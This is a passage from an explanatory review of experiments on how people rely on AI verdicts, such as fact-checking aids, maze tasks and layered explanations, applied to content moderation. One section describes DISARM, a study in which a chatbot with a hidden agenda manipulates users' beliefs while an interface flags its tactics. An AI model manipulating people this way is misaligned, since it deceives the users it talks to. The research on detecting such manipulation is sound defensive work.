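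The "evidence" in Kornowicz's study was also limited to SHAP values, which describe only the model's own calculation. Participants could not use them to check the model against outside information, as a moderator can by reading a thread.

### One suggestion or several arguments?

One experiment tested evaluative AI in a setting closer to moderation. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, people can report illegal content to a platform but must explain why they think it is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) built a reporting page modelled on Facebook's and analysed how 450 people in Germany used it.

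Each participant went through a feed of twelve posts, ten harmless and two illegal, and had to match the illegal ones to a provision of German law. A third had no AI, a third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

| Share choosing the right provision | One suggestion | Balanced arguments |
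|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The difference between the two displays was large when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, the difference was not statistically significant, though the experiment was too small to show that the displays were equally good. Balanced arguments took longer. When the AI was right, the median time was 236 seconds with balanced arguments and 204 seconds with a single suggestion.

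The arguments were less balanced than the name suggests. To create an error, the researchers gave the wrong provision stronger arguments and often gave the others weak ones or placeholders. People resisted these slanted arguments much better than a wrong suggestion with a rationale.

The benefit was greatest when the suggested provision was wrong but close, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. It was smaller when the suggested provision was irrelevant, such as one on forging data, because people often noticed those errors anyway. This is encouraging for moderation, where plausible errors are the hardest to catch.

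People's explanations did not improve along with their choices. Two trained annotators rated the reasons people wrote and found no reliable differences among the three groups. Balanced arguments did not make people more lenient either. When the AI's error was to suggest a provision that was too broad, 92 per cent of those with balanced arguments chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81 per cent of those with one suggestion, but the difference was not significant.

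### The DeepMind fact-checking study

The most detailed comparison of displays is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which studied people who check facts in a chatbot's answers. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority view served as the correct answer.

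The researchers then trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the sentences. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected exact quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave an overall judgment. Its confidence was the share of repeated runs that agreed, as in the café example.

Before testing any displays, the researchers looked at how to divide the work between people and the AI. The AI judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly. People recruited online and working without help judged 75.1 per cent correctly individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right about 169 times and the majority vote about 200 times. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. This complementary performance came from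 routing cases by confidence, without showing anyone an explanation.

The next question was whether the AI could help people with the 280 hard cases, even though it was worse at them than people were. The researchers set up ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked without help. Eight saw different selections from the AI's output, which had five parts:

- search results, with links and short extracts
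- evidence, meaning the quotations the AI had selected, which always appeared together with the search results
- reasoning about each claim
- judgments of whether the claims and the sentence were accurate
- confidence in the overall judgment

The ninth display was a debate. It showed two full outputs without confidence, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

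The group without help was accurate 67.3 per cent of the time. Only search results with evidence raised accuracy significantly, to 73.3 per cent. Search results alone gave 68.7 per cent. The debate gave 64.9 per cent, slightly worse than no help, so balanced arguments evidently don't help in every form. People may have stopped reading the debate because it contained twice as much text as any other display.

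The averages conceal large differences between cases that the AI judged correctly and cases that it got wrong.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The formula reproduces these averages. The AI was right on 60.5 per cent of the hard cases, so the formula gives 0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 = 73.3 for evidence, as reported. For the group without help it gives 67.4, which differs from the reported 67.3 only by rounding. The caption of one chart gives 69.3 for this group, which doesn't match the split figures. The figure of about 45 per cent comes from solving the formula using the reported 86 and 69.8.

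The display with reasoning and judgments helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. People over-relied on the AI when its judgment appeared with reasoning or confidence, and they did significantly worse than people without help when the AI was wrong. Showing the judgment alone also lowered accuracy in those cases, but not significantly.

Jain and colleagues suggest that evidence may be safer because it can be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. A person who reads the quotation without the conclusion can use it to reach a different answer. Similarly, a thread that the AI has misread still contains the reply about cockroaches.

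Sources can also help when the AI does give an answer. Sun cites a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources.

In a further test, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of anyone who reached 80 per cent accuracy, but people who saw the reasoning and judgments still over-relied on them. Every display slowed people down, and evidence slowed them considerably. Across the ten groups, people completed about 14 sentences an hour.

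### The advantage disappears with practice

Jain and colleagues then repeated the evidence display with more people so they could take majority votes. When they used those votes for the 280 hard cases and the AI's answers for the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent when people had no help. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

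A later wave supports that suspicion. By then people from the same pool had done more fact-checking, and without help they got 74.1 per cent of the hard cases right, up from 67.3. Showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and the display with all five parts reduced it to 70.0 per cent. Following the AI could now lower their accuracy more because they were better at judging the cases themselves.

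A platform that tests displays on newly hired moderators could therefore choose one that doesn't help the same people six months later, or makes them perform worse. It would have to repeat the test as they gained experience.

### The best display depends on the queue

The DeepMind figures come from cases where the AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time. A display that encourages people to follow the AI should do better on a queue where the AI is usually right. We can use the formula to estimate roughly how much better, if we assume people's accuracy in each kind of case stays the same as *p* changes.

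| AI's accuracy on the queue (*p*) | No help | Search results and evidence | Plus reasoning and judgments | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 73% | 70% | 60% |
| 70% | 68% | 75% | 74% | 70% |
| 80% | 69% | 76% | 78% | 80% |
| 90% | 70% | 78% | 82% | 90% |

Adding the AI's reasoning and judgments to the evidence makes reviewers more accurate once the AI is right about 74 per cent of the time. But above about 76 per cent, the AI alone is more accurate than people with either display. A person who sees the AI's judgment is therefore the most accurate option only in the narrow range between those figures. Above that range, a platform that cared only about accuracy would not use a reviewer. If the law or the platform's own policy requires a person to decide, showing the judgment would still give better results than showing only the evidence.

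The experiment on illegal content leads to a similar conclusion. Based on its figures, showing people one suggestion becomes better than showing them balanced arguments when the AI is right about 86 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, the AI alone would choose the right provision more often than people would with either display.

These thresholds are only illustrations. The cases in a queue where the AI is right 90 per cent of the time are probably easier for people too, so reviewers' accuracy would not stay the same. The calculation also gives every mistake equal weight, although a platform may consider it worse to leave up a threat than to remove a joke.

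In a queue of only AI-flagged posts, *p* is the AI's precision, which was 0.55 or lower both in the café example and on random Bluesky posts. If moderators behaved like DeepMind's fact-checkers, showing them evidence without a verdict would work better in queues like these.

A designer could also change the display from case to case. Kornowicz describes a 2023 study in which Ma and colleagues gave everyone the explanation but showed the recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right. People thought more independently and over-relied on the AI less. Jain and colleagues matched displays to levels of confidence, but this was no more accurate than using one display for all the cases they sent to people. The fuller displays helped most on high-confidence cases, where the AI alone was even more accurate.

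### Can a reviewer set the verdict aside?

The DeepMind study is the strongest evidence for leaving out the AI's verdict, but it didn't directly test showing the verdict later, because each display showed all its contents at once. Buçinca and colleagues' "update" design comes closer to testing a delay, although their participants made their first decision with no evidence from the AI.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the DeepMind results to moderators. The participants were online workers with no special training in fact-checking. The researchers chose the confidence threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they reported the results, which may make the routing look better than it is. The AI was also from an earlier generation. A current model would make fewer mistakes on those sentences, and the remaining ones might be harder for people to spot.

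A reviewer who sees the verdict first might still correct it after examining the evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people plenty of time to do that. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to judge 48 two-choice questions each, about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and revised their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a last estimate.

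Half of them also received research questions, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group got 73 per cent right and the others 74 per cent, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone got 75 per cent.

When GPT-4 was wrong, people were on average more confident in its answers after 20 minutes of research than they had been before. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. Experts thought that only 39 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

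Writing down an estimate before seeing the AI's answer did not prevent any of this. But everyone in the experiment saw the answer before doing the research, so the experiment can't show how much better they would have done without it. The topics were also far outside most participants' knowledge. A moderator who knows the hate speech rule and speaks the language of the post is better placed to recognise a contradiction.

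Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants were right more often when they exchanged fewer messages with the model, and most often when they exchanged none. One explanation is that they answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. A team can achieve complementary performance this way without the person ever finding a flaw in the AI's reasoning.

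Withholding the verdict may be difficult. Recchia and colleagues warn that people may lean towards a model's answer even when they only guess what it is. If a queue contains only flagged posts, moderators know that the AI has objected to each post before they read it, so hiding the label conceals only which rule it chose and how confident it was. A platform could mix in posts that the AI had cleared, so that a post's presence in the queue no longer revealed the verdict, but moderators would then spend part of their time on posts they wouldn't otherwise have to review.

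## Do people open the deeper layers when they should?

A thread can help a moderator correct a wrong verdict only if the moderator opens it. Opening many threads isn't enough if the AI was right in most of them. In the café example, the AI was wrong about 45 of the 100 posts it flagged under rule 4. If two moderators each open 40 of the threads, one might open 35 where the AI was wrong and five where it was right, while the other opens ten where it was wrong and 30 where it was right. Both have an opening rate of 40 per cent, but the first has a chance to correct 25 more errors.

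### The price of checking

People often accept an AI's wrong answer even when they have an explanation that could expose it. Some researchers put this down to mental biases such as anchoring. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that it is closer to a choice between engaging with the task, by solving it themselves or checking the AI's work, and accepting the AI's answer. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. On this account, people check when checking takes little effort compared with what they stand to gain.

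This could explain why explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the AI's reasons took about as much effort as reading the passage, so the explanation saved them no work. A one-line rationale for a one-line post may not save any work either.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the trade-off in words, but a rough formula makes it easier to apply to a moderator:

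seconds of checking per error caught = seconds per check / (chance the verdict is wrong × chance the check reveals it)

Suppose reading a thread takes eight seconds and reveals four out of five errors. If the AI is wrong about one post in ten, the moderator spends 8 / (0.1 × 0.8) = 100 seconds reading threads for each error caught, which is the time allowed for five posts. If the AI is wrong about 45 posts in 100, that falls to about 22 seconds.

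Moderators decide whether to open a deeper layer based on how often they think the AI is wrong, and their estimate may be far from the real error rate. A fluent rationale can make a verdict seem reliable, so they see less reason to open the thread even when the AI is wrong. The AI's record on similar posts could correct that impression, but in the café example it is in the last layer, which a moderator who already trusts the verdict has little reason to open.

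### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, using mazes because their difficulty is easy to vary. Each maze had four exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50.

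Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its route, either coloured in on the maze or written beside it as directions such as "left, left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route carefully could find the error.

The table shows how over-reliance changed. The estimates are on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points. A negative number means less over-reliance, and a range that includes zero means no clear difference.

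| Change in the task or display | Change in over-reliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, answer only | +3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Coloured route added, easy maze | −0.16 (−2.17 to 1.68) |
| Coloured route added, medium maze | −0.92 (−2.08 to 0.31) |
| Coloured route added, hard maze | −1.74 (−2.76 to −0.89) |
| Coloured route instead of written, medium maze | −1.63 (−2.78 to −0.56) |
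| Coloured route instead of written, hard maze | −1.63 (−2.57 to −0.69) |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, hard maze | −0.93 (−1.46 to −0.41) |

The coloured route clearly helped only in the hard mazes, where checking the AI's answer without it took the most work. The written directions gave the same route but were harder to follow, and people who had them over-relied on the AI about as much as people who saw only its answer. Paying more for correct answers also made people more careful.

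In a small exploratory study, the researchers made the errors more obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this accepted, on average, none of the wrong answers. People evidently don't follow an AI when they can see that it's wrong.

The last study measured how much people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The study adjusted the offer after each choice to find the point at which the person valued the two options equally. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 credits more, worth about two cents, for the coloured route than for the written directions.

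These results support the cost-benefit account, but participants in the maze tasks didn't have to open the explanations. The routes were always on the screen, and the researchers inferred from people's answers whether they had used them. The explanations were also unusually helpful, because a coloured route shows every step, so a bad step is visible. Vasconcelos and colleagues call these routes highlights, but the highlighted words in a moderation tool show only what influenced the verdict.

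A rationale often has no visibly wrong step. A moderator who checks the statement "The post compares older people to scavenging birds" against the café post will find that it is true. That check is quick, but it can't reveal the error, which depends on who wrote the post. The closest equivalent to a coloured route would be a thread that opened at the message in which the author mentions her walking club. To do that, the system would have to identify which message mattered, and an AI that could do so might have reached the right verdict in the first place.

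### When the evidence is one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) recorded whether people opened evidence. They asked 208 online participants to imagine that they had to publish assessments of whether claims were true. Each person saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Below were two boxes, each containing a document that the AI had used. Clicking on a box revealed the document on the same page, without the name of its source.

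The AI was right about half the claims. For each claim, participants had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The researchers divided the participants into three groups of about 70. One group read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the AI's level of certainty, such as a conflict between the documents. The third read only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

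| | No written reasons | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

All but three of the 208 people opened at least one document. This is far more checking than other researchers have seen. According to Warren and colleagues, participants in a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues clicked on an AI's source links 22 to 28 per cent of the time. In a 2024 study, the figure for health questions was about 7 per cent.

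Warren and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. Their documents opened on the same page, their written explanations referred to the documents, and fact-checking may have felt more important than ordinary question answering. The second reason can't explain much of the difference, because the group without written explanations opened the most documents. The third is doubtful too, given how rarely people checked the answers to health questions. The first, ease of access, is the most likely, although comparing separate experiments can't prove it. Participants also had minutes rather than seconds for each claim.

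The wording of the task may also matter. In a pre-test, the researchers first asked people whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the AI. When the researchers added the time limit and asked whether to use the AI's prediction, people paid more attention to the AI. Only five people took part, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a moderator might check the thread more often when asked "Does this post break rule 4?" than when asked "Do you agree with the AI?"

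### Does the rationale keep people from the evidence?

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people clearly inspected the documents less when the AI gave written reasons. The researchers think the reasons, alone or together with one of the documents, often told people enough to decide. For example, one claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI's reasons quoted the most important sentence in one document, which said that "a good wind site could generate it in three years or less".

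This may be why less inspection did no measurable harm. Participants used wrong predictions about as often with written reasons as without them, and the differences in the table were not statistically significant. The researchers planned the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small increase in over-reliance.

The finding is less reassuring for explanations that leave out the decisive evidence. A moderator can skip the rest of the thread if the rationale quotes the reply about cockroaches, but a rationale that only says the post likens migrants to insects gives them a reason to stop reading before they reach the decisive evidence. Warren and colleagues also warn that explanations could mislead by quoting evidence selectively or out of context. Their participants were fairly good at noticing this, but the researchers doubt that people would do as well with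 longer documents.

People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more (r = 0.26) and the evidence less (r = −0.29). The correlations are weak, but they suggest that people more inclined to accept the AI's verdict are less inclined to open the layer that could change their minds. They don't show whether trust or use came first, although one participant described distrust coming first: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

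A designer could respond by making the rationale less self-contained, for example by starting it with "Judged without the thread" whenever the model had not received the thread. Moderators could read this label in about a second and know what might be wrong. It would help only if it appeared on some posts and not others, because moderators would soon stop noticing a label that was always there.

Getting people to open the evidence solves only part of the problem. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, the evidence was already on the screen, but people did worse on cases the AI got wrong when the screen also showed its reasoning and judgments.

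### Effort includes reading

Readers have to click to open a deeper layer and then read through it. Interviews and observations suggest that the reading can put people off even when the layer is already open.

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed six home-care nursing staff in Germany. In their notes on one nurse, they wrote that users "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence", and that people want only "the bottom line" at busy times but will tolerate more detail on quieter evening shifts. Another nurse described working on "autopilot" after ten shifts in a row.

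These remarks cover only a handful of people, and they mostly concern instructions and paperwork, not AI decisions that the nurses had to approve. Still, they raise the possibility that the same person may open a layer at nine in the evening and ignore it at noon, a difference that would not show up in a short experiment. A platform that measured opening rates in a quiet trial could overestimate how often moderators would open the layers during a surge of reports. Meske and colleagues recommend layers and drew sample screens for them, but did not test the screens with users.

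*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of DISARM, an interface that uses layered explanations to warn people when a chatbot is trying to manipulate them. The researchers watched 12 volunteers use a prototype while talking to a chatbot with a hidden agenda. The prototype put a small tag under each manipulative message, naming the type of pressure. Opening the message showed which words were manipulative and why. A panel beside the conversation listed every tactic so far, with definitions and excerpts.

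Participants noticed the tags and opened messages when they wanted to know more, but they rarely used the panel, even though it was on the screen throughout. They described the amount of information as overwhelming and preferred to get on with the conversation. They did find the warnings easier to understand in layers. One called "going deeper" useful but said that the same detail for every message would be "a lot".

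Participants were also less interested in the details when the manipulation was already obvious. This fits the cost-benefit account, since they had little to learn from an explanation of something they already knew. For a moderator, however, skipping the details is risky when a verdict seems obvious but is wrong.

Smith and colleagues replaced the panel with a short summary that users could open, then tested the new version with 488 people. On a scale of 0 to 100, people who talked to the chatbot without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with DISARM moved 3.3 points. This is a large effect, but the study compared the whole interface with no warnings, so it doesn't show how much the layers contributed.

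The tags were also unusually reliable, because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each message. When the researchers used an AI classifier to detect the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly matched those of human judges. A moderation system has no comparable source for whether a post breaks the rules, so its first layer could be wrong and lead the moderator away from the evidence.

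### Who should open the layer?

If people don't open layers at the right moments, the system could open them instead. In DISARM, a notice appears in the middle of the screen after the chatbot's third reply, whether or not the user wants it. After that, the user decides when to look. The volunteers had mostly favoured this arrangement, and some thought repeated warnings would become a burden.

The difficulty is knowing when to intervene. If a system could detect its wrong verdicts, it would correct them, so it needs an indirect sign that a reviewer should look further. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used the reviewer's trust in the AI as that sign. People with degrees answered 30 school science questions in a row, and doctors made 30 diagnoses in a row from lists of symptoms. For each problem, participants decided alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final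 decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The doctors' next decisions varied considerably with that rating. They accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. These figures cover only cases in which the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's.

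Srinivasan and Thomason then compared three groups, each with 30 people for the science questions and 20 doctors for the diagnoses. One group never saw explanations and another always did. People in the third saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when their last trust rating was 4 or lower.

At those moments of low trust, the timed explanations reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31 per cent compared with no explanations, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10 to 19 per cent. Showing explanations every time did not bring similar gains and made the doctors less accurate. The researchers suspect that people in this group saw many misleading explanations and stopped trusting them.

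In a similar experiment on high trust, the system gave reasons why its own answer might be wrong whenever the last trust rating was above 8. This reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent and improved accuracy by 8 to 20 per cent. Giving such reasons every time was less effective. With an overconfident AI, it was worse than giving none, at least when trust was high. Combining the two kinds of timed explanation worked better than using either alone.

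Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. When the system showed a supporting explanation, participants had to wait 15 seconds before they could decide. In another experiment, a ten-second pause at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance even without an explanation. But the wait can't easily explain why timed explanations worked better than constant ones, because the constant ones came with the same delay. Either delay would take up at least half of a moderator's 20 seconds.

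The method also depends on information that a moderation platform may not have. Participants reported their trust after every problem, just after learning whether the AI had been right. Moderators may never learn whether the AI was right about a case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but the estimates were not accurate enough to identify moments of low and high trust.

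A platform could open the thread automatically when the post is a reply, when the AI's confidence is low, or when the rationale contradicts the verdict. The reply rule would open the thread for the remark about things crawling out of the walls even if the AI's confidence was high and the moderator agreed with the verdict, whereas the confidence rule would not. But if some threads open automatically, moderators may take a closed thread as a sign that the verdict is safe.

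None of these studies showed the same layer to one group on request and to another automatically. The nearest comparison is Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment, where people who had to click for the AI's advice did about as well as people who saw it automatically after 30 seconds. But that layer contained the AI's recommendation rather than evidence against it.

### Staged display against everything at once

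None of the studies above tested layering directly. A direct test would give one group the material in stages and another group the same material all at once, then count the errors each group caught. Warren and colleagues kept the documents behind a click for everyone. Srinivasan and Thomason's results favour selective detail over constant detail, but their system decided when to show explanations, and participants could not ask for one when it was withheld.

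Muralidhar (2025) studied progressive disclosure directly in a Georgia State University dissertation, *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*. In the first of its two studies, 30 people used Notion, a text editor with an AI writing tool, and rated how transparent it was. They then saw a prototype that explained the AI's text step by step, with highlighted keywords, word clouds and short videos. A bar showed transparency rising from low to high as the user moved through the screens.

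Muralidhar improved the prototype using people's opinions of it, then asked for opinions again after showing a one-minute video of the new version. Her second study collected opinions of a similar design for a medical AI from 50 people, including eight doctors and eight medical students. She concludes that progressive disclosure works for building transparent interfaces and that the order of the explanations matters. The Notion study compared a product that explained nothing with a prototype that explained a great deal. People could have liked the explanations just as much on a single screen. A bar showing that the system is becoming more transparent may also affect how transparent users say it is.

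Other support for layers comes from people's stated preferences. Alamoudi and Solaiman (2026), in *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, surveyed 60 people about a proposed tool for summarising patients' reviews. About 45 per cent preferred explanations that combined text with visuals or keywords, which is part of why the researchers recommend layered explanations. But people who want both text and pictures may not want to click to see either, and nobody in the survey had used the tool.

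The second E-meter study and Kornowicz's income experiment came closer to a direct test, since in each, one group had to press a button to see material that another group could see without pressing anything. But Springer and Whittaker reported no comparison for the E-meter study, and Kornowicz's buttons revealed only the model's own calculation, so on the cost-benefit account participants had little to gain from pressing them.

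## Which forms of detail help a reviewer catch errors?

A deeper layer helps a reviewer catch errors only if it contains something that could show the verdict is wrong. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that any explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, they think this matters more than whether the explanation is faithful.

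Two of their examples explain the AI's answer by highlighting the important words in a text. In one, the AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers Ulm and highlights his birthplace in a trusted source, so the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. In the other, the AI decides that a film review is positive and highlights the critic's praise for the special effects at the start. The critic ends by calling the film terrible, so someone who reads only the highlights will wrongly agree with the AI.

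Highlights on "pensioners" and "seagulls" in the café post have the same weakness, because they can't show whether the exception applies.

Fok and Weld list 29 experiments on AI advice. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's advice in only five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 experiments, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

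The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, which makes a close fit easier to find. One of the five successes, Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, is also doubtful because participants may have done well without verifying anything.

Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to what computer scientists call certificates, which are proposed solutions that make a hard problem easy to check. For example, it can take exponentially long to find a way to colour a large network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once.

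The certificate has to cover the whole question, though. If the question is which of three maze exits is nearest, a path drawn to one exit proves that you can reach it, but not that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit only if the AI drew the shortest path to each of the three. Similarly, to confirm that the café post breaks rule 4, a moderator has to know both that it compares people to animals and that no exception covers it, so a rationale that establishes only the comparison is not enough.

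### When is it reasonable to follow the AI?

Over-reliance is an *outcome-graded* measure, in Fok and Weld's terms, so nobody can apply it until they know the right answer. It can also grade the same behaviour differently. If a bank officer follows the AI's advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults, the officer's reliance counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other.

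Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which counts people as relying on the AI appropriately if they accept its advice when they can expect it to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. Suppose a moderator judges 70 per cent of flagged posts correctly. In the café queue, where the AI is right about 55 flagged posts in 100, the moderator should favour their own judgment. If the AI were right about 95 in 100 and the moderator couldn't check its verdicts, accepting them would be reasonable. An outcome-graded count would still record the five wrong verdicts as over-reliance.

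Good outcome-graded reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10 per cent of the time, but whose explanations let anyone see when it is right. Avery, who is 80 per cent accurate alone, and Blake, who is 50 per cent accurate, both accept its correct answers and solve the rest themselves:

Avery: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 per cent

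Blake: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55 per cent

Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, yet Blake gets nearly half of the images wrong.

A reviewer who goes only by the AI's overall record will either always follow the AI or never follow it, so the two can't achieve complementary performance, which means doing better together than either would alone. To achieve it, the reviewer needs information about the specific case. Experimenters know the right answers, so they can test which forms of detail provide this information by counting how often reviewers are right to follow or overrule the AI.

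### Source passages or a written justification?

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared detail that people could check with arguments for the AI's answer. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three popular articles about threatened animals. For example, the AI might say that a study had used motion-activated cameras. The researchers had replaced about 30 per cent of the AI's answers with plausible errors.

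Depending on their group, participants could click a button beside an answer to see the whole article, three passages picked from it by a keyword-based search method, or a justification written by a language model. The researchers excluded articles for which a participant had hardly used the button, so the results describe people who used it.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI's justification |
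|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The estimates come from the published averages. If *w* is the share of wrong answers that people caught, then:

share judged correctly − share accepted = 0.3 × (2*w* − 1)

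For the justification group, this gives 80.8 − 86.5 = −5.7 percentage points, so *w* is about 0.40. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but Irons and colleagues confirm that people who read justifications were significantly worse at judging the wrong answers. These people took less time largely because they stopped objecting.

The experiment may exaggerate the danger. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, even wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. Some of the model's explanations disputed a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept them. A model that assessed each answer neutrally might have misled people less.

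Passages have a weakness too, since a search can miss the one that matters. In the café thread, a keyword search based on the rationale would probably miss the author's mention of a walking club for over-seventies, because it contains neither "pensioners" nor "seagulls".

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, score verifiability. They sort answers into four groups by whether the AI is right and whether a rater can tell from the answer alone. They then measure how accurately raters judge each group when shown the justification as well, and average the four results. A rater who accepts every answer scores 1 on the two groups where the AI is right and 0 on the other two, for an average of 0.5, even if the AI is right 90 per cent of the time.

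Most of the raters were language models. In a check with 19 students, the models' ratings agreed only moderately with the students'. The students judged 83.6 per cent of mathematical answers correctly when the answers came without a justification and 80.9 per cent when they came with one.

Rewriting justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose, or in simpler language did not reliably raise scores, and all three lowered them on school arithmetic problems. Adding information from outside the justification worked better. Comparing a solution with other attempts at the same problem raised scores in mathematics by 0.02 to 0.08. Marking the claims that a stronger model had found doubtful raised scores on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09.

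These results suggest that adding new evidence helps more than changing the layout. But a language model doesn't lose its place in a long paragraph, so the score may understate how much layout helps people. Experiments with human readers have found larger effects from layout.

### The same reasons as a map

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a language model's rationale into an *argument map*, a diagram whose lines link each reason to the conclusion it supports or opposes. The ten people who were first shown a rough version complained that it had too many boxes and too much text. One suggested three or four layers with three to five boxes in each.

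The finished system works in four steps:

1. GPT-5.4 breaks the reasoning into premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion.
2. It links them as support or objection, which the screen distinguishes by colour and line style.
3. It shortens each statement to a few words, usually two things and the relation between them.
4. The screen shows the main structure first. Readers can open and close branches singly or all together, and see a full sentence by hovering over its box.

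A map for the café post might have "violates rule 4" as its conclusion, the post's comparison of pensioners to birds in a supporting box, and the exception in an opposing branch.

The researchers made the text version by arranging the map's full statements under headings and in bullet points, so both groups received the same reasons.

In a 2 × 2 design, each of the 204 participants saw either maps or text, with either verbal or visual problems. A verbal problem might involve using a timetable to work out when someone could have gone to the park. For visual problems, participants chose the missing shape that completed the pattern in a grid.

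Everyone did 15 problems, ten of them hard. For each one they gave an answer, read the rationale and could then change their answer. The system didn't display a separate recommendation, but in five problems the rationale argued for a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues used four measures:

- **Over-trust** is over-reliance, as a share of the AI's wrong answers.
- **Under-trust** is under-reliance, as a share of the AI's right answers.
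- **Error correction** is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one.
- **Appropriate trust** is the share of all problems in which they accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one.

The table shows how the map changed the results compared with text. Participants also rated their experience afterwards.

| Map compared with text | Verbal problems | Visual problems |
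|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | −14.4 points | no significant change |
| Under-trust | no significant change | +18.6 points |
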